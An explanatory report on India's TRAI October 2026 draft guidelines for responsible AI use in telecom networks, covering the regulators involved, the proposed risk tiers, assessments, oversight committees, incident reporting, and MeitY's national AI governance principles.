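# India's October 2026 draft rules for AI in telecoms and the role of sector regulators in governing AI

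## Who makes rules for AI and for telecoms in India

The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) is the public body that regulates telephone and internet services in India. On 30 October 2026 it published draft guidelines on the responsible use of artificial intelligence (AI) in telecom networks and services, with written comments due by 27 November. TRAI wants telecom companies to apply the India AI Governance Guidelines consistently, according to the official statement reported by the news agency IANS in *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026). Those national guidelines set out the government's principles for AI in every industry.

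As of the first week of December 2026, India had no general AI statute like the European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems across the whole economy. An Indian company that uses AI can consult the national guidelines and must obey some cross-sector rules, which apply to an activity, such as handling personal data, whatever the industry. Its other obligations depend largely on its sector regulator, the public body that supervises its industry, such as TRAI for telecoms or the Reserve Bank of India for banks.

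### TRAI, DoT and MeitY

TRAI began work on 20 February 1997. Telephone service in India had been a government monopoly, and the central government set the prices. Once private companies entered the market, they needed a regulator independent of the government, which owned their largest competitor, so Parliament moved the power over tariffs to a separate authority. According to TRAI's *History*, its rules also cover interconnection (the terms on which one company's network carries another's calls) and quality of service. TRAI also settled disputes until 2000, when a separate court-like body, the Telecommunications Dispute Settlement and Appellate Tribunal, took over that role. The tribunal also hears appeals against TRAI's decisions.

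TRAI also advises the government. Under section 11 of the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India Act, 1997, it can make recommendations on its own initiative or when the licensor asks for them. These can cover subjects such as the terms of a licence and its revocation when a company breaks those terms. The same Act lets the central government issue directions to TRAI. The Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research group, concludes in its guide to the Act that TRAI is not the completely independent regulator that the Supreme Court envisioned.

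The Department of Telecommunications (DoT), part of the Ministry of Communications, licenses telecom companies. Under section 3 of the Telecommunications Act, 2023, anyone who wants to provide telecom services, run a network or possess radio equipment must obtain an authorisation from the central government, on terms that the government prescribes. "Central government" here means DoT, according to the law firm AZB & Partners (2023). TRAI can advise on the terms of an authorisation, but DoT writes them.

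"Authorisation" is replacing "licence" as the term, and both words will be in use for some time. Under the old system, a company signed a detailed licence agreement with the government, in most recent cases the Unified Licence. DoT brought the authorisation provisions of the 2023 Act into force on 23 June 2026, according to the law firm AZB & Partners. Another law firm, Khaitan & Co (2026), says DoT notified the detailed rules for core telecom services on 24 June. Those rules cover companies with their own networks and "virtual" operators, which sell service over somebody else's. DoT describes the change on its website, in *India's Telecom Regulatory Framework Enters Its Biggest Transformation Since the Unified Licence*, as a move from contractual agreements to statutory rules.

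Existing companies may migrate to an authorisation or keep their current licence until it expires. A licence with no stated period stays valid for five years, according to PRS Legislative Research's *The Telecommunications Bill, 2023*. For some years, then, one company may hold a contractual licence while its competitor holds an authorisation under the new rules, and TRAI's October draft applies to both.

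A different ministry, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), leads AI policy for the whole government and wrote the national guidelines. It issued them on 5 November 2025, after more than 2,500 submissions on an earlier draft (Khaitan & Co, 2025). The official statement on TRAI's October draft gives their release date as February 2026. The most likely explanation is that the government promoted them again that month, when its press office published a backgrounder, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026). India also has an AI Safety Institute, which does research, drafts standards and tests systems. It is part of the government's national AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, according to MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025).

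TRAI wrote the October draft to apply MeitY's principles to companies that hold permissions from DoT. The draft involves all three bodies because MeitY does not license telephone companies and neither DoT nor TRAI leads national AI policy.

### Six instruments

These bodies can put their wishes to a telecom company in several forms, and the names are easy to confuse.

- A statute is a law that Parliament passes, such as the Telecommunications Act, 2023.
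- A licence condition is a term that DoT attaches to a company's permission to operate, for example the requirement in the 2026 rules to keep telecom network data inside India.
- A regulation is a general rule that TRAI makes under a power in its own Act, usually after publishing a draft, as it did in March 2026 with proposed changes to its rules on commercial calls and messages.
- A direction is a formal instruction from TRAI to one or more companies to do something or to stop doing it.
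- A recommendation is advice from TRAI to the government, which then decides whether to act on it.
- A guideline is a published statement of how a public body expects companies to behave.

The October draft belongs to the last kind, and so do MeitY's national guidelines.

### What telecom companies use AI for

The load on a mobile network changes by the hour. AI software can forecast where demand will rise and shift capacity there before calls start to fail. TRAI's chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, included this kind of traffic management among the uses of AI he described to an industry audience on 14 September 2026. The Pioneer's *TRAI chief urges safeguards and oversight for telecom AI* (2026) reports that he sees a shift under way from conventional automation to much more autonomous networks.

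Fault prediction is a related use. The software compares current equipment readings with those that came before past breakdowns, so engineers can repair a part while it still works. In January, Lahoti said operators were using AI to plan and optimise their networks, predict maintenance needs and control fraud, according to BestMediaInfo's *AI reshaping telecom operations, raises transparency and accountability concerns*. He was speaking at an event on AI in telecoms that brought together operators, equipment makers, startups and research institutions (TRAI, 2026). By March he had added spectrum management, cybersecurity, energy saving and customer experience to the list, according to The Hitavada's *AI becoming integral to how networks are designed, experienced* (2026).

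Fraud and spam detection analyses customers' activity rather than equipment. A company searches its records for patterns that resemble those of known offenders, which might include a newly activated SIM card making hundreds of very short calls a day. The company can then label the calls, block them or suspend the account. According to Vision IAS's summary of its position, *AI regulation in India should follow risk-based approach* (2026), TRAI counts protection against unsolicited communications, the official term for spam, among the benefits of AI. Lahoti said in September that AI can also make frauds and scams more sophisticated.

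In customer service, automated assistants answer questions about bills, plans and faults, and pass the harder ones to staff.

These uses can go wrong in different ways. A poor answer from a chatbot wastes a customer's time. A wrong decision about traffic can degrade service for everyone in an area, and if engineers rely on one AI system for a vital function, that function can fail when the system does. Lahoti called this the danger of new single points of failure. He asked whether staff could quickly override an incorrect decision, and whether service could continue without the AI. The main worry with fraud detection is that the software will mark a legitimate customer or business as harmful. Someone who loses a phone number that way may also lose the means of complaining, and quite possibly access to a bank account, since Indian banks send one-time passcodes to mobile phones.

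Such mistakes could affect a very large number of people. India had 1,374.69 million telephone subscribers at the end of October 2026, according to TRAI figures in Business Standard's *Telecom subscriber base rises to 137.46 cr; Jio leads net additions* (2026). That figure counts connections, and many people have more than one. It also includes SIM cards in vehicles, electricity meters and other machines. Excluding those, India had 1,157.11 million mobile connections, as Baburajan K (2026) reports in *Airtel Beats Jio in Mobile Subscriber Additions in October 2026*.

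Reliance Jio had 513.7 million mobile subscribers and Bharti Airtel 496.9 million, together about 77 percent of India's mobile market. At that size, a regulator might care about even a small error rate. For example, if Jio used a fraud filter that wrongly flagged one connection in a thousand, it would wrongly flag about 514,000 connections.

Public e-services, trade, national security and emergency response also depend on these networks, according to the official statement of 30 October. At the start of December 2026, TRAI mandated customer rebates for long outages, Business Standard reported. Companies owe these rebates whatever the cause of the outage, while the October draft covers how they choose, test and supervise AI that might cause one.

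### From the 2022 consultation to the 2026 draft

TRAI's work on AI started on 6 June 2019, when DoT asked it to recommend how to use AI and big data in telecoms. The government's 2018 telecom policy had called for the use of both in the sector. TRAI published a consultation paper, *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in Telecommunication Sector* (2022), and sent DoT its recommendations on 20 July 2023, with a covering letter that sets out this history (TRAI, 2023).

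TRAI's answer went well beyond telecoms, proposing an independent statutory authority for AI in all sectors. The government has been slow to respond. In an undated Lokmat Times report, *TRAI's AI recommendations under govt review; MeitY engages academia on trustworthy AI*, TRAI's chairman said the recommendations were with the government and pointed to projects MeitY had started with universities and research bodies on testing whether AI systems are trustworthy.

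| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 5 August 2022 | TRAI publishes its consultation paper on AI and big data in telecoms, with comments due by 16 September |
| 20 July 2023 | TRAI sends its recommendations to the government |
| December 2023 | Parliament passes the Telecommunications Act, which repeals the Indian Telegraph Act of 1885 |
| 5 November 2025 | MeitY issues the national guidelines, by the date that Khaitan & Co give |
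| 21 January 2026 | TRAI holds its event on AI in telecoms, ahead of an international AI summit in India |
| 23–24 June 2026 | DoT starts to replace telecom licences with authorisations |
| 30 October 2026 | TRAI publishes its draft guidelines on AI in telecom networks and services |
| 27 November 2026 | The period that TRAI set for written comments ends |

Three years after TRAI, India's telecom regulator, advised the government to create a single authority for AI, no such authority exists, and TRAI has drafted AI guidelines for its own industry. *TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms* (Kumar, 2026) reports that the draft would require Jio, Airtel, Vodafone Idea and other operators to set up internal committees to govern their AI. TRAI did not have to wait for Parliament to write the draft, and other regulators could do the same for banks, insurers or hospitals. India might then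 get most of its AI rules one industry at a time, without Parliament voting on an AI law.

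## What the October 2026 draft would require of telecom companies

Under the October draft, a telecom company would supervise its own AI, following a board-approved policy, and would report only the more serious failures to TRAI. Newspapers described the draft in some detail on 30 and 31 October. Their reports agree on most of the duties, but some of the differences affect how much work a company would have to do.

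### How TRAI came to write the draft

TRAI discussed AI with the industry for much of 2026 before it published the draft. TRAI (2026) expected the discussions at its January event to contribute to the India AI Impact Summit, an international meeting held in New Delhi the following month. At the summit, on 20 February, TRAI held a session on "Responsible AI in Telecom" for executives, policymakers and technology experts. According to the news site Goemkarponn (2026), they discussed governance frameworks, operational problems and the safeguards companies would need as AI becomes central to running networks and serving customers.

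Lahoti, TRAI's chairman, was more specific in a speech on 14 September at an event held by the Cellular Operators Association of India (COAI). He wanted operators and technology companies to assess risks, test models before deployment, keep logs of decisions and retain human oversight of high-impact systems, according to The Pioneer. Six weeks later, the draft included most of these measures as duties.

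The draft seems to require less than the decision logs proposed earlier, as news reports on it mention records of incidents. An incident record begins when somebody notices a problem, while a decision log also covers the thousands of decisions that looked fine at the time. An engineer investigating why a network failed at seven in the evening may need to see what the software did at six.

Lahoti also warned against regulating AI too prescriptively and against ignoring a new technology until it causes trouble. He preferred rules that "focus on outcomes and risks" and did not want regulation to tie the industry to one technical design while the technology is changing fast.

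The draft fits the point about technology well, since a company's duties do not seem to depend on what kind of model it uses. It fits the point about outcomes less well, because most of the duties are procedures, such as forming a committee, obtaining an approval or reviewing a document every year. The draft apparently sets no maximum error rate, since no newspaper reports one, so a company could follow every procedure and still run a spam filter that blocks too many legitimate callers. A single rate would be hard for TRAI to choose, because an error rate that customers would tolerate in a chatbot could be disastrous in software that handles emergency calls.

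TRAI accepts that AI may make telecoms more efficient. But it is worried about biased results, shifts in model behaviour and deliberate attacks, according to EconoTimes' *India’s TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026). A biased model treats some people or places worse than others without good reason. For example, if a company trains a fraud filter mostly on records from big cities, the filter may flag seasonal workers who change SIM cards when they move between states. A model's results can also get worse even if the model stays the same, because conditions no longer resemble the data it learned from. Software that learned a district's network traffic before a new railway line opened will probably misjudge the evening rush afterwards. An attacker might also send the software false readings, so that a crowded part of the network looks empty and loses capacity.

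In all three cases, TRAI is concerned about the network's resilience, meaning its ability to keep working through a fault or recover quickly, especially in its critical components. TRAI also has an administrative reason, which is to give the industry more "clarity, predictability and accountability", according to the official statement that IANS reported. The industry already has the national guidelines but no telecom version of them.

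### Which companies and which AI

The draft's full title, as TRAI (2026) lists it, refers to both telecom networks and the provision of telecom services. EconoTimes reports that the draft covers licensed companies that provide telecom services and companies with permission to establish, operate, maintain or expand a network. A company that runs infrastructure for others and has no retail customers could therefore be covered too.

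The draft would cover companies with licences under either the older Telegraph Act or the newer Telecommunications Act, according to Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory*. If TRAI had left out the older licences, it would have exempted many of the country's largest networks.

The draft covers companies that use AI in their networks or services, or plan to. Because it covers plans, the duties begin while a company can still choose a different product or decide against using AI. The draft appears not to cover AI unrelated to networks or services, such as software an operator uses to sort job applications, which would fall under other laws.

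Equipment makers such as Nokia and Ericsson are building AI into advanced telecom networks, according to Free Press Journal. But a manufacturer that only sells to operators is not itself an operator, so TRAI would regulate it indirectly, through the operators that buy its equipment.

A hypothetical operator with ten million subscribers can show what the duties would involve. It wants to introduce AI traffic-management software from an equipment maker and a customer-service chatbot that its own staff built on an outside supplier's language model. Kumar uses the same two systems to explain TRAI's risk tiers.

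### The AI policy and its yearly review

The operator would first write an AI policy and get its board, or an equivalent governing body, to approve it. According to Free Press Journal, the policy must cover risk assessment, approval of new systems, data governance, human oversight and the handling of customers' complaints. TRAI would set these topics, and the company would decide what to write under each. For example, the policy might name the engineers who can switch off the traffic software and limit which account details the chatbot can read.

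Board approval makes it harder for directors to claim later that they didn't know the network department had bought a risky system. It also means rival operators could have quite different policies, each of them valid. For example, Jio might require a month of trials and Airtel a week. TRAI's approach would be flexible but somewhat less consistent, although consistency is one of its stated reasons for writing the guidelines.

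News reports differ on what the company would then have to review at least once every financial year (April to March in India). EconoTimes reports that the company would review the policy, while Kumar reports that its AI committee would review the AI systems.

A policy review checks whether the company's rules are still sensible, while a system review checks whether the software still works. An operator with fifty AI systems would have one document to review under the first account and fifty systems under the second. System reviews would also do more to address one of TRAI's own worries, because rereading a policy won't reveal that the traffic software has become less accurate.

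The two newspapers' accounts are compatible, and TRAI may well want what both describe. A company planning its budget would be wise to assume it does until TRAI publishes a final version.

### Three risk tiers

Next, the operator would put each AI system into a high, medium or low risk tier. EconoTimes lists the factors it would weigh:

- how much the system matters to the network and to the provision of services
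- its financial and operational outcomes
- its potential effects on consumers

Kumar suggests that software managing network traffic could be high-risk because a wrong decision could disrupt mobile service in an area, while a chatbot that answers routine questions may belong in a lower tier. These are the newspaper's examples, and Kumar does not attribute them to TRAI.

The three factors readily justify treating the traffic software and the chatbot differently. The traffic software directly affects whether calls connect. Its mistakes can cost the operator money, including rebates to customers after long outages, and can affect everyone in a district at once. The chatbot carries no traffic, and a wrong answer about a data plan usually wastes some of the customer's time and leads the company to apologize.

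A chatbot's tier depends on what the operator allows it to do. If the operator later lets it block lost SIM cards and transfer numbers to new ones, a fraudster who talks it into a transfer could receive somebody else's banking passcodes. A low tier would then be hard to justify, even though the chatbot would look the same to most customers.

Fraud filters are also hard to classify because their risk level depends on how the factors are combined. Suppose a company scores each factor from 1 (low) to 3 (high). Its fraud filter might get 1 for importance to the network (calls still connect without it), 2 for financial and operational outcomes, and 3 for effects on consumers (it can cut people off). The filter is medium-risk if the company averages the scores, which gives 2, but high-risk if it uses the highest score.

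Lahoti's September speech suggests he would want the stricter answer. He wanted such filters to have suitable thresholds, safeguards and reviews, because a wrong flag can damage a reputation or cut somebody off. The news reports give no weights or cut-off points for the three factors, so on their account each company would have to devise its own method.

It is also unclear how much a low-risk tier would reduce a company's obligations. In January, according to Vision IAS's summary, TRAI favoured regulatory oversight for high-risk uses and self-regulation for low-risk ones. The October draft, as newspapers describe it, goes further. An officer must approve each system, the company must record every AI incident, and human oversight extends to all AI systems, according to Jagran's *AI के सुरक्षित इस्तेमाल पर TRAI सख्त* (2026), a Hindi report from the news agency PTI. Presumably the tiers would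 determine how thorough the checks are, since they would otherwise serve little purpose. An operator's policy could, for instance, require three months of trials for a high-risk system and a few days for a low-risk one.

### Assessments and approval before use

EconoTimes reports that a telecom operator would have to complete validation, conformity and impact assessments before introducing an AI system. Kumar writes that at this stage the company must check that the system works correctly, produces fair results and functions reliably.

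As the terms are usually used, validation tests whether a system does its job under realistic conditions, conformity assessment checks whether it meets the standards and rules that apply to it, and impact assessment examines who would suffer if it failed, and how badly.

The operator could validate its traffic software by running it on records from the previous month and comparing its choices with what the engineers did. Ideally, the records would include a festival or a storm, because software that handles normal traffic may still fail when many more people call at once. The conformity assessment might check that the supplier keeps network data inside India, as the 2026 authorisation rules require. For the impact assessment, engineers would need to know which hospitals, police stations and emergency lines depend on the parts of the network that the software controls.

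Fairness matters in traffic management because the software allocates scarce capacity among customers. If the operator sets it to maximise total data use, it may keep moving capacity from villages to city centres, where people stream more video. Total use would rise while rural customers' calls got worse. To notice this, the operator would have to compare results by area.

The chatbot needs different tests. Staff could give it several thousand old customer questions in each language it is meant to handle and check the answers against the company's prices and terms. They would also have to check what it does with personal data and what happens to customers who cannot make it understand their problem.

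EconoTimes reports that the assessments apply before "deployment or modification". Including modifications could be expensive, because many companies regularly retrain their models on new data and suppliers of language models often replace one version with another. If the operator retrains its traffic software every week and each retraining counts as a modification, it would owe 156 assessments a year for that system alone. If only major changes count, the operator could avoid most of that work, but a small update from a supplier might change the software's behaviour without anyone testing it first. A sensible rule would probably depend on how much the system's behaviour changes, which the company can only find out by testing it. A practical compromise might be to require a short, automatic test after every change and the full assessments for larger ones.

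Once the assessments are complete, a designated officer would have to approve each AI system before anyone uses it, so the chatbot and the traffic software would each need a signature. The officer works for the company, and no newspaper reports that the company must ask TRAI for permission. This makes the process faster than a licence application would be, but an officer who reports to the manager waiting for the new software may find it difficult to refuse.

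### Human oversight and data

According to Kumar, employees would have to monitor AI systems and intervene when the systems make incorrect decisions. Free Press Journal describes the duty as "appropriate" human supervision, meant to reduce the risks of automated decision-making. The appropriate kind of supervision depends heavily on how fast the system works.

An engineer cannot approve every decision when software adjusts thousands of pieces of radio equipment within seconds, so the operator could set limits on the software instead. It might let the software move up to a fifth of a district's capacity on its own and require an engineer's consent for anything larger. Engineers would also need an alarm when call failures rise and a control that returns the network to its previous settings. Lahoti's September questions about overriding the AI and running the service without it are a fair test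 of such an arrangement. The operator could try out the arrangement by switching the software off on a night with little traffic.

If an employee had to read each of the chatbot's answers before the customer saw it, the employee might as well answer the customer directly. Staff could instead read a sample of conversations each day and take over whenever a customer asks for a person. Some wrong answers would go uncorrected for a while, which is tolerable for questions about data plans but would be much less so if the chatbot could transfer phone numbers.

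TRAI would also require companies to handle data securely and lawfully. An operator may find this harder for its chatbot than for its traffic software, although the chatbot is in the lower tier. The chatbot processes names, bills and complaints, as well as any private details customers type. Traffic software can often work with totals, such as the number of phones connected in an area, without identifying their owners. The word "lawfully" adds no new standard, so a company would have to consult India's cross-sector rules on personal data to learn what it requires.

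### The committee

Each company would have an AI Governance and Safety Committee headed by a senior executive. Kumar reports that the company would set up the committee with its board's approval, and that the committee would review how AI systems perform, identify risks and make sure problems are corrected.

This gives the company three levels of control. The board approves the policy, the designated officer approves individual systems, and the committee monitors those systems afterwards. At the imaginary operator, the committee might learn after three months that the traffic software drops calls around one railway station every evening. It could have the supplier retrain the software, or have engineers manage that area by hand until the software is retrained.

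A committee of this kind can be useful because no single department sees every effect of an AI system. Network engineers notice failed calls, customer service hears complaints, and the legal department learns about data problems. Bringing them together under someone senior enough to overrule a department head is reasonable. They all work for the operator, though, so if the traffic software saves it a great deal of money, the committee that judges the software's safety will include people whose budgets depend on it. An independent member or an outside audit would reduce that problem, but newspapers report neither as part of the draft.

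### Responsibility for suppliers' systems

The operator would be accountable for its traffic software even though somebody else wrote it. According to EconoTimes, the draft treats systems the same way whether a company develops them itself, gets them from a supplier or combines the two. Hindustan Times reports in *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026) that telecom companies would be "directly answerable" for anything that goes wrong with their AI.

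The combined case is likely to be common. EconoTimes mentions a platform from Nokia and the chipmaker NVIDIA on which telecom operators can build AI agents for use across network operations. These agents are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. If an agent made a bad decision, the operator might blame the platform and Nokia might blame the operator's instructions. The operator would be accountable to TRAI either way.

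The rule is convenient for customers, who have contracts with the operator and have probably never heard of the supplier, and for TRAI, which already supervises the operator. It also gives the operator a reason to demand more from its suppliers. The operator would need a supplier's test results to complete its assessments, advance notice of updates to comply with the rule on modifications, and the supplier's help, and possibly its data, to investigate a failure. Suppliers wouldn't automatically provide these, so the operator would have to negotiate for them.

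Jio and Airtel are probably large enough to get such terms from most suppliers. A small virtual operator that rents a standard chatbot may have to accept whatever contract the supplier offers. It would then be accountable for software it can't inspect or change, and its only real choice would be whether to use it. TRAI might think it reasonable to force that choice on a company, at least for high-risk systems.

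If the supplier's software caused an outage, the operator would be accountable to TRAI but could still claim its losses from the supplier under their contract.

### Incidents and reports to TRAI

A company would have to record and investigate every AI incident and rate its severity as critical, high, moderate or low. It would have to report critical and high-severity incidents to TRAI and keep the others in its own records.

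A company assigns a risk tier to a system before using it, based on what could go wrong, and a severity level to an incident afterwards, based on what happened. The two are easy to confuse, partly because both use the words "high" and "low", but a system in a low tier can cause a severe incident, and most failures of a high-risk system may be minor.

The table below shows four invented incidents at the imaginary operator. The tiers follow Kumar's illustration. Free Press Journal reports that TRAI has not yet defined the severity criteria, so the severity levels are guesses at how a company might classify such events.

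| System and tier | Invented incident | Possible severity level | Report to TRAI? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic software, high-risk | During a flood, it moves capacity away from a district, and emergency calls fail for three hours | Critical | Yes |
| Traffic software, high-risk | It underestimates the crowd at a cricket match, and mobile data slows down for forty minutes | Moderate | No |
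| Chatbot, lower-risk | It shows several thousand customers the account details of other people | High | Yes |
| Chatbot, lower-risk | It gives a dozen customers the wrong price for a roaming pack, and the company refunds them | Low | No |

The flood and the wrong price are easy to classify, but the cricket match is harder. Forty minutes of slow data is a nuisance for most people, but the crowd might number fifty thousand, and someone in it might have needed an ambulance. One company could in good faith rate the incident moderate and another could rate it high, and only one of them would report it to TRAI.

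A company also has a reason to choose "moderate" in doubtful cases, because it classifies its own incidents and would have to explain them to the regulator. Clear criteria would help with both problems. TRAI could set thresholds for the number of people affected and the length of the disruption, and treat certain events, such as failed emergency calls, as critical regardless of size.

TRAI could build on an existing standard for recording AI failures and harms, which the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, DoT's technical arm, released in December 2025 (Bansal, 2025, *India’s Telecom Regulator Introduces a Framework to Document AI Incidents*).

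TRAI has also not specified a deadline for reports. Companies would report in a "prescribed format and timeframe", according to Free Press Journal. The right deadline depends on how TRAI wants to use the reports. It would need them within hours to warn other operators that a particular product is failing. If it wants to learn why systems fail, it could wait some weeks for a proper investigation, because companies reporting on the first evening will often get the cause wrong. It could also ask for a short notice at once and a full report later.

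A more basic question is what counts as an AI incident. Suppose a construction crew cuts a cable, the AI traffic software redirects calls to a route with too little capacity, and the district loses service. The software did not cause the original fault, but a person might have chosen a better route. To decide whether this was an AI incident, the operator would have to work out what would have happened without the AI.

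Some harms are difficult to record because they build up over time. A fraud filter may wrongly flag one connection in a thousand every week for years without causing an outage or a security breach, and its overall accuracy would still look excellent. Each error on its own might qualify as a low-severity incident, if the company noticed it at all. Whether TRAI received a report would depend on someone adding up the errors.

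### Two databases and customers' complaints

The draft probably calls for two central databases, one for AI incidents and another for reports of AI-related harm to telecom users, including how the company resolved them. This is EconoTimes's account, which is the most exact. Jagran mentions a single database for both, while Free Press Journal uses the plural and adds that the systems must help companies investigate, mitigate and resolve problems.

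"Central" could mean one register for the whole country or one for each company. Free Press Journal and Jagran both describe databases that the companies would keep, so the second is more likely. The difference matters when several operators use the same product. If the traffic software caused a moderate incident at three operators in one month, each would record its own and none would have to tell TRAI, whereas a national register would show all three together. The government has considered such a register for AI incidents in critical infrastructure, including telecoms and power, according to Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure*.

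Keeping records of complaints as well as incidents is useful because customers report problems that engineers' instruments don't measure. If three hundred people complain in a week that a chatbot will not let them cancel a service, each complaint is minor, and the chatbot may be working as its designers intended. But together the complaints show a problem that no engineer would have recorded as an incident.

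The database of harm works only if somebody recognises that AI was involved. This is simple with the chatbot, since the customer was talking to it. But a customer whose calls keep failing cannot tell whether the cause is the traffic software, a broken antenna or a thick wall. The operator's staff would have to trace the complaint back to the software, and an overworked call centre may just record "poor signal". Similarly, a customer whose number has been blocked by mistake won't know that software made the decision unless the company says so.

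Missed fraud is harder still. In his September speech, Lahoti said a scam may begin with a call or message, continue on a digital platform or under a false identity, and end in a bank payment. "Consumers experience the change as one event," he said, while institutions often see only separate parts of it. He therefore wanted operators, platforms, banks and the authorities to coordinate, and to share only the information a specific purpose requires. If an operator's AI fails to flag the scammer's first call, the victim will most likely complain to the bank, and the operator may never learn that its filter missed anything. A complaints database inside one telecom company can supply only part of the information this coordination needs.

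The company's AI policy would have to explain how customers can complain and obtain a remedy. TRAI already has regulations on telecom complaints, which it amended on 2 November 2026, three days after it published the AI draft. It would be simplest for a company to use its existing complaints process and mark the cases that involve AI. A separate AI complaints desk would be of little use to customers who do not know that AI caused their problem.

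### Costs, dates and systems already in use

EconoTimes reports that TRAI gives no estimate of compliance costs and sets no date for a final decision. Free Press Journal and Jagran also give no cost estimate or date.

Some costs, such as assessments and oversight staff, would grow with the number of AI systems. Others, including the policy, the committee and the databases, would be about the same for any company. If these fixed costs were 20 million rupees a year, as an illustration, Jio would pay about 0.04 rupees for each of its 513.7 million mobile subscribers, while a virtual operator with 200,000 subscribers would pay 100 rupees for each. Small companies could reduce the difference by sharing services or, if TRAI accepts it, by having a committee of three people who meet twice a year.

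The draft gives no date, so companies are unsure when to start. The comment period ended on 27 November, and TRAI can still change any of the duties. An operator buying traffic software now may sign a contract for several years, so it has some reason to ask the supplier for test results and notice of updates before the guidelines are final. Companies can wait to set up the databases until TRAI has decided what a report should contain.

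Free Press Journal notes that Jio and Airtel already use AI to identify customers and prevent fraud. It is too late for an officer to approve these systems before their first use. TRAI could require companies to assess all existing systems by a set date, which would create a lot of work at once. Or it could wait until each system is next modified, but then filters that already block numbers might go unassessed for some time.

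## The case for working through existing regulators

The government argues for using existing regulators mainly because the risk of an AI system depends mostly on what it is used for. A language model that answers a phone company's customers' questions about roaming packs can do little damage. If a hospital uses the same model to summarise patients' records, a mistake could kill someone. A single rule for both uses would either waste the phone company's money or fail to protect the patients. The national guidelines, which a committee wrote for MeitY, therefore recommended that India govern the applications of AI through sector regulators rather than regulate the underlying technology.

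Sector regulators also have a head start. TRAI already has staff, legal powers and decades of dealings with the companies it supervises, while a new authority would have to hire people who understand radio networks, banking, insurance and medicine. Lahoti's September speech, also covered in The Pioneer's *AI offers huge opportunity, but safeguards, human oversight essential* (2026), shows TRAI's knowledge of its industry. A general AI regulator would probably learn as much in time, but it would have to learn from the industry it was regulating.

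Working through TRAI was also fairly quick. It published its telecom draft less than a year after MeitY released the national guidelines.

The committee admitted one weakness in this argument, that officials and regulators often lack the technical grounding to manage AI risks. TRAI's engineers may know how a network fails but have little experience of testing a machine-learning model. The committee proposed training, plus technical help from the AI Safety Institute. India would then keep its scarce AI specialists in one place and lend them to regulators. This is cheaper than building an AI laboratory inside each regulator, but it works only if the institute has enough specialists to lend.

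### How the committee wrote the guidelines

The work began in 2023, when the government set up an advisory group on AI under its Principal Scientific Adviser. A subcommittee wrote a draft report, which MeitY opened for public comment on 6 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology released AI governance guidelines*. In July, MeitY appointed a second committee to review the responses and write the final text.

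Much of the approach dates from the January report. AZB & Partners' *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025) explains that the report proposed governing AI by principles and coordinating the work across the whole government. The second committee had to turn these proposals into recommendations that ministries, regulators and companies could carry out.

Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, chaired the second committee. The other members included officials from MeitY, fellows of the government think tank NITI Aayog, a partner in a law firm and a co-founder of a technology think tank. Avinash Agarwal came from DoT, and the guidelines cite his 2024 conference paper with Manisha Nene on standardising AI incident reports. The published list includes nobody from TRAI, the Reserve Bank or any other sector regulator. Their absence is odd because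 the guidelines assign so much of the work to them, although government bodies commented on the January draft.

MeitY released the guidelines on 5 November 2025. The Press Information Bureau's official announcement, *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025), is dated the same day, and AZB & Partners also give that date. Digital Policy Alert gives 4 November, which is probably a mistake.

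The statement on TRAI's draft dates MeitY's guidelines to February 2026, as does The Indian Awaaz's *TRAI issues draft guidelines to seek inputs on responsible use of AI* (2026). That date almost certainly refers to a second launch of the same text, because the February backgrounder described the guidelines as "releasing in AI Impact Summit 2026" but linked to the November file in its reference list.

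### The seven principles

The committee calls its principles sutras, after the short statements of doctrine in Sanskrit literature. It adapted them from a set that a Reserve Bank committee published for the financial sector in August 2025. The principles therefore started with one sector regulator, became national policy and have now reached a second sector regulator.

- **Trust is the Foundation:** people will not adopt AI widely unless they trust the technology, the organisations that build it and the bodies that supervise it.
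- **People First:** humans should keep final control over AI systems as far as possible.
- **Innovation over Restraint:** other things being equal, responsible innovation takes priority over caution.
- **Fairness and Equity:** developers should design and test systems so that the results do not discriminate, especially against marginalised communities.
- **Accountability:** developers and the companies that deploy AI are responsible according to their function, the risk of harm and the care the law expects of them.
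- **Understandable by Design:** users and regulators should get clear explanations of a system, as far as is technically feasible.
- **Safety, Resilience and Sustainability:** systems should withstand shocks, give early warning of trouble and use resources sparingly.

The third principle is weaker than it sounds because it applies only "other things being equal", which excludes most of the difficult cases. A system that might cut off emergency calls, for example, is not equal to one that can't. The principle mainly helps when a regulator is choosing between two rules that protect people equally well and should pick the one that hinders companies less.

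This list is too general to inspect a company against. Fairness in a bank might mean that two people with the same income and debts get the same answer on a loan, while in a mobile network it might mean that villages keep a reasonable share of capacity when a city is busy. Someone has to define the word for each industry, and the government argues that the regulator who already deals with loans, or with network capacity, will do it best.

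### Existing laws first

The committee grouped its recommendations under six headings. Infrastructure and capacity building cover ways to spread AI, such as subsidised computing power and training courses. The other four (policy and regulation, risk mitigation, accountability, and institutions) deal with controlling it.

The committee concluded that "a separate law to regulate AI is not needed", given its assessment of the risks at the time. Most of the harms it considered were already illegal. A person who uses a cloned voice to impersonate someone commits an offence under the criminal code and the Information Technology Act, whatever software made the recording. A company that exaggerates what its AI can do breaks consumer law. If an employer's recruitment software rejects disabled applicants because of their disability, the Rights of Persons with Disabilities Act applies. An annex to the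 guidelines lists the statutes that cover each kind of harm.

Where the laws have gaps, the committee preferred to amend them one at a time. For example, AI that reads medical images could be misused to determine a foetus's sex, so the committee wanted the government to review the law against revealing it, which Parliament passed to stop sex-selective abortion. This supports the case for specialists, because a health official would probably think of the risk early, while someone drafting a general AI statute could easily miss it.

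A second gap affects telecom companies directly. The Information Technology Act of 2000 protects "intermediaries" from liability for what other people send through them, as long as they don't start the transmission, choose who receives it or change its content. Telecom companies count as intermediaries, and Airtel is clearly acting as one when it carries a customer's message. But the protection probably does not apply when an operator's chatbot writes its own answer to a customer, because the operator's system produced the words. The committee thought the Act should be amended to settle how the law classifies AI systems and who is liable for them, which TRAI cannot do in guidelines.

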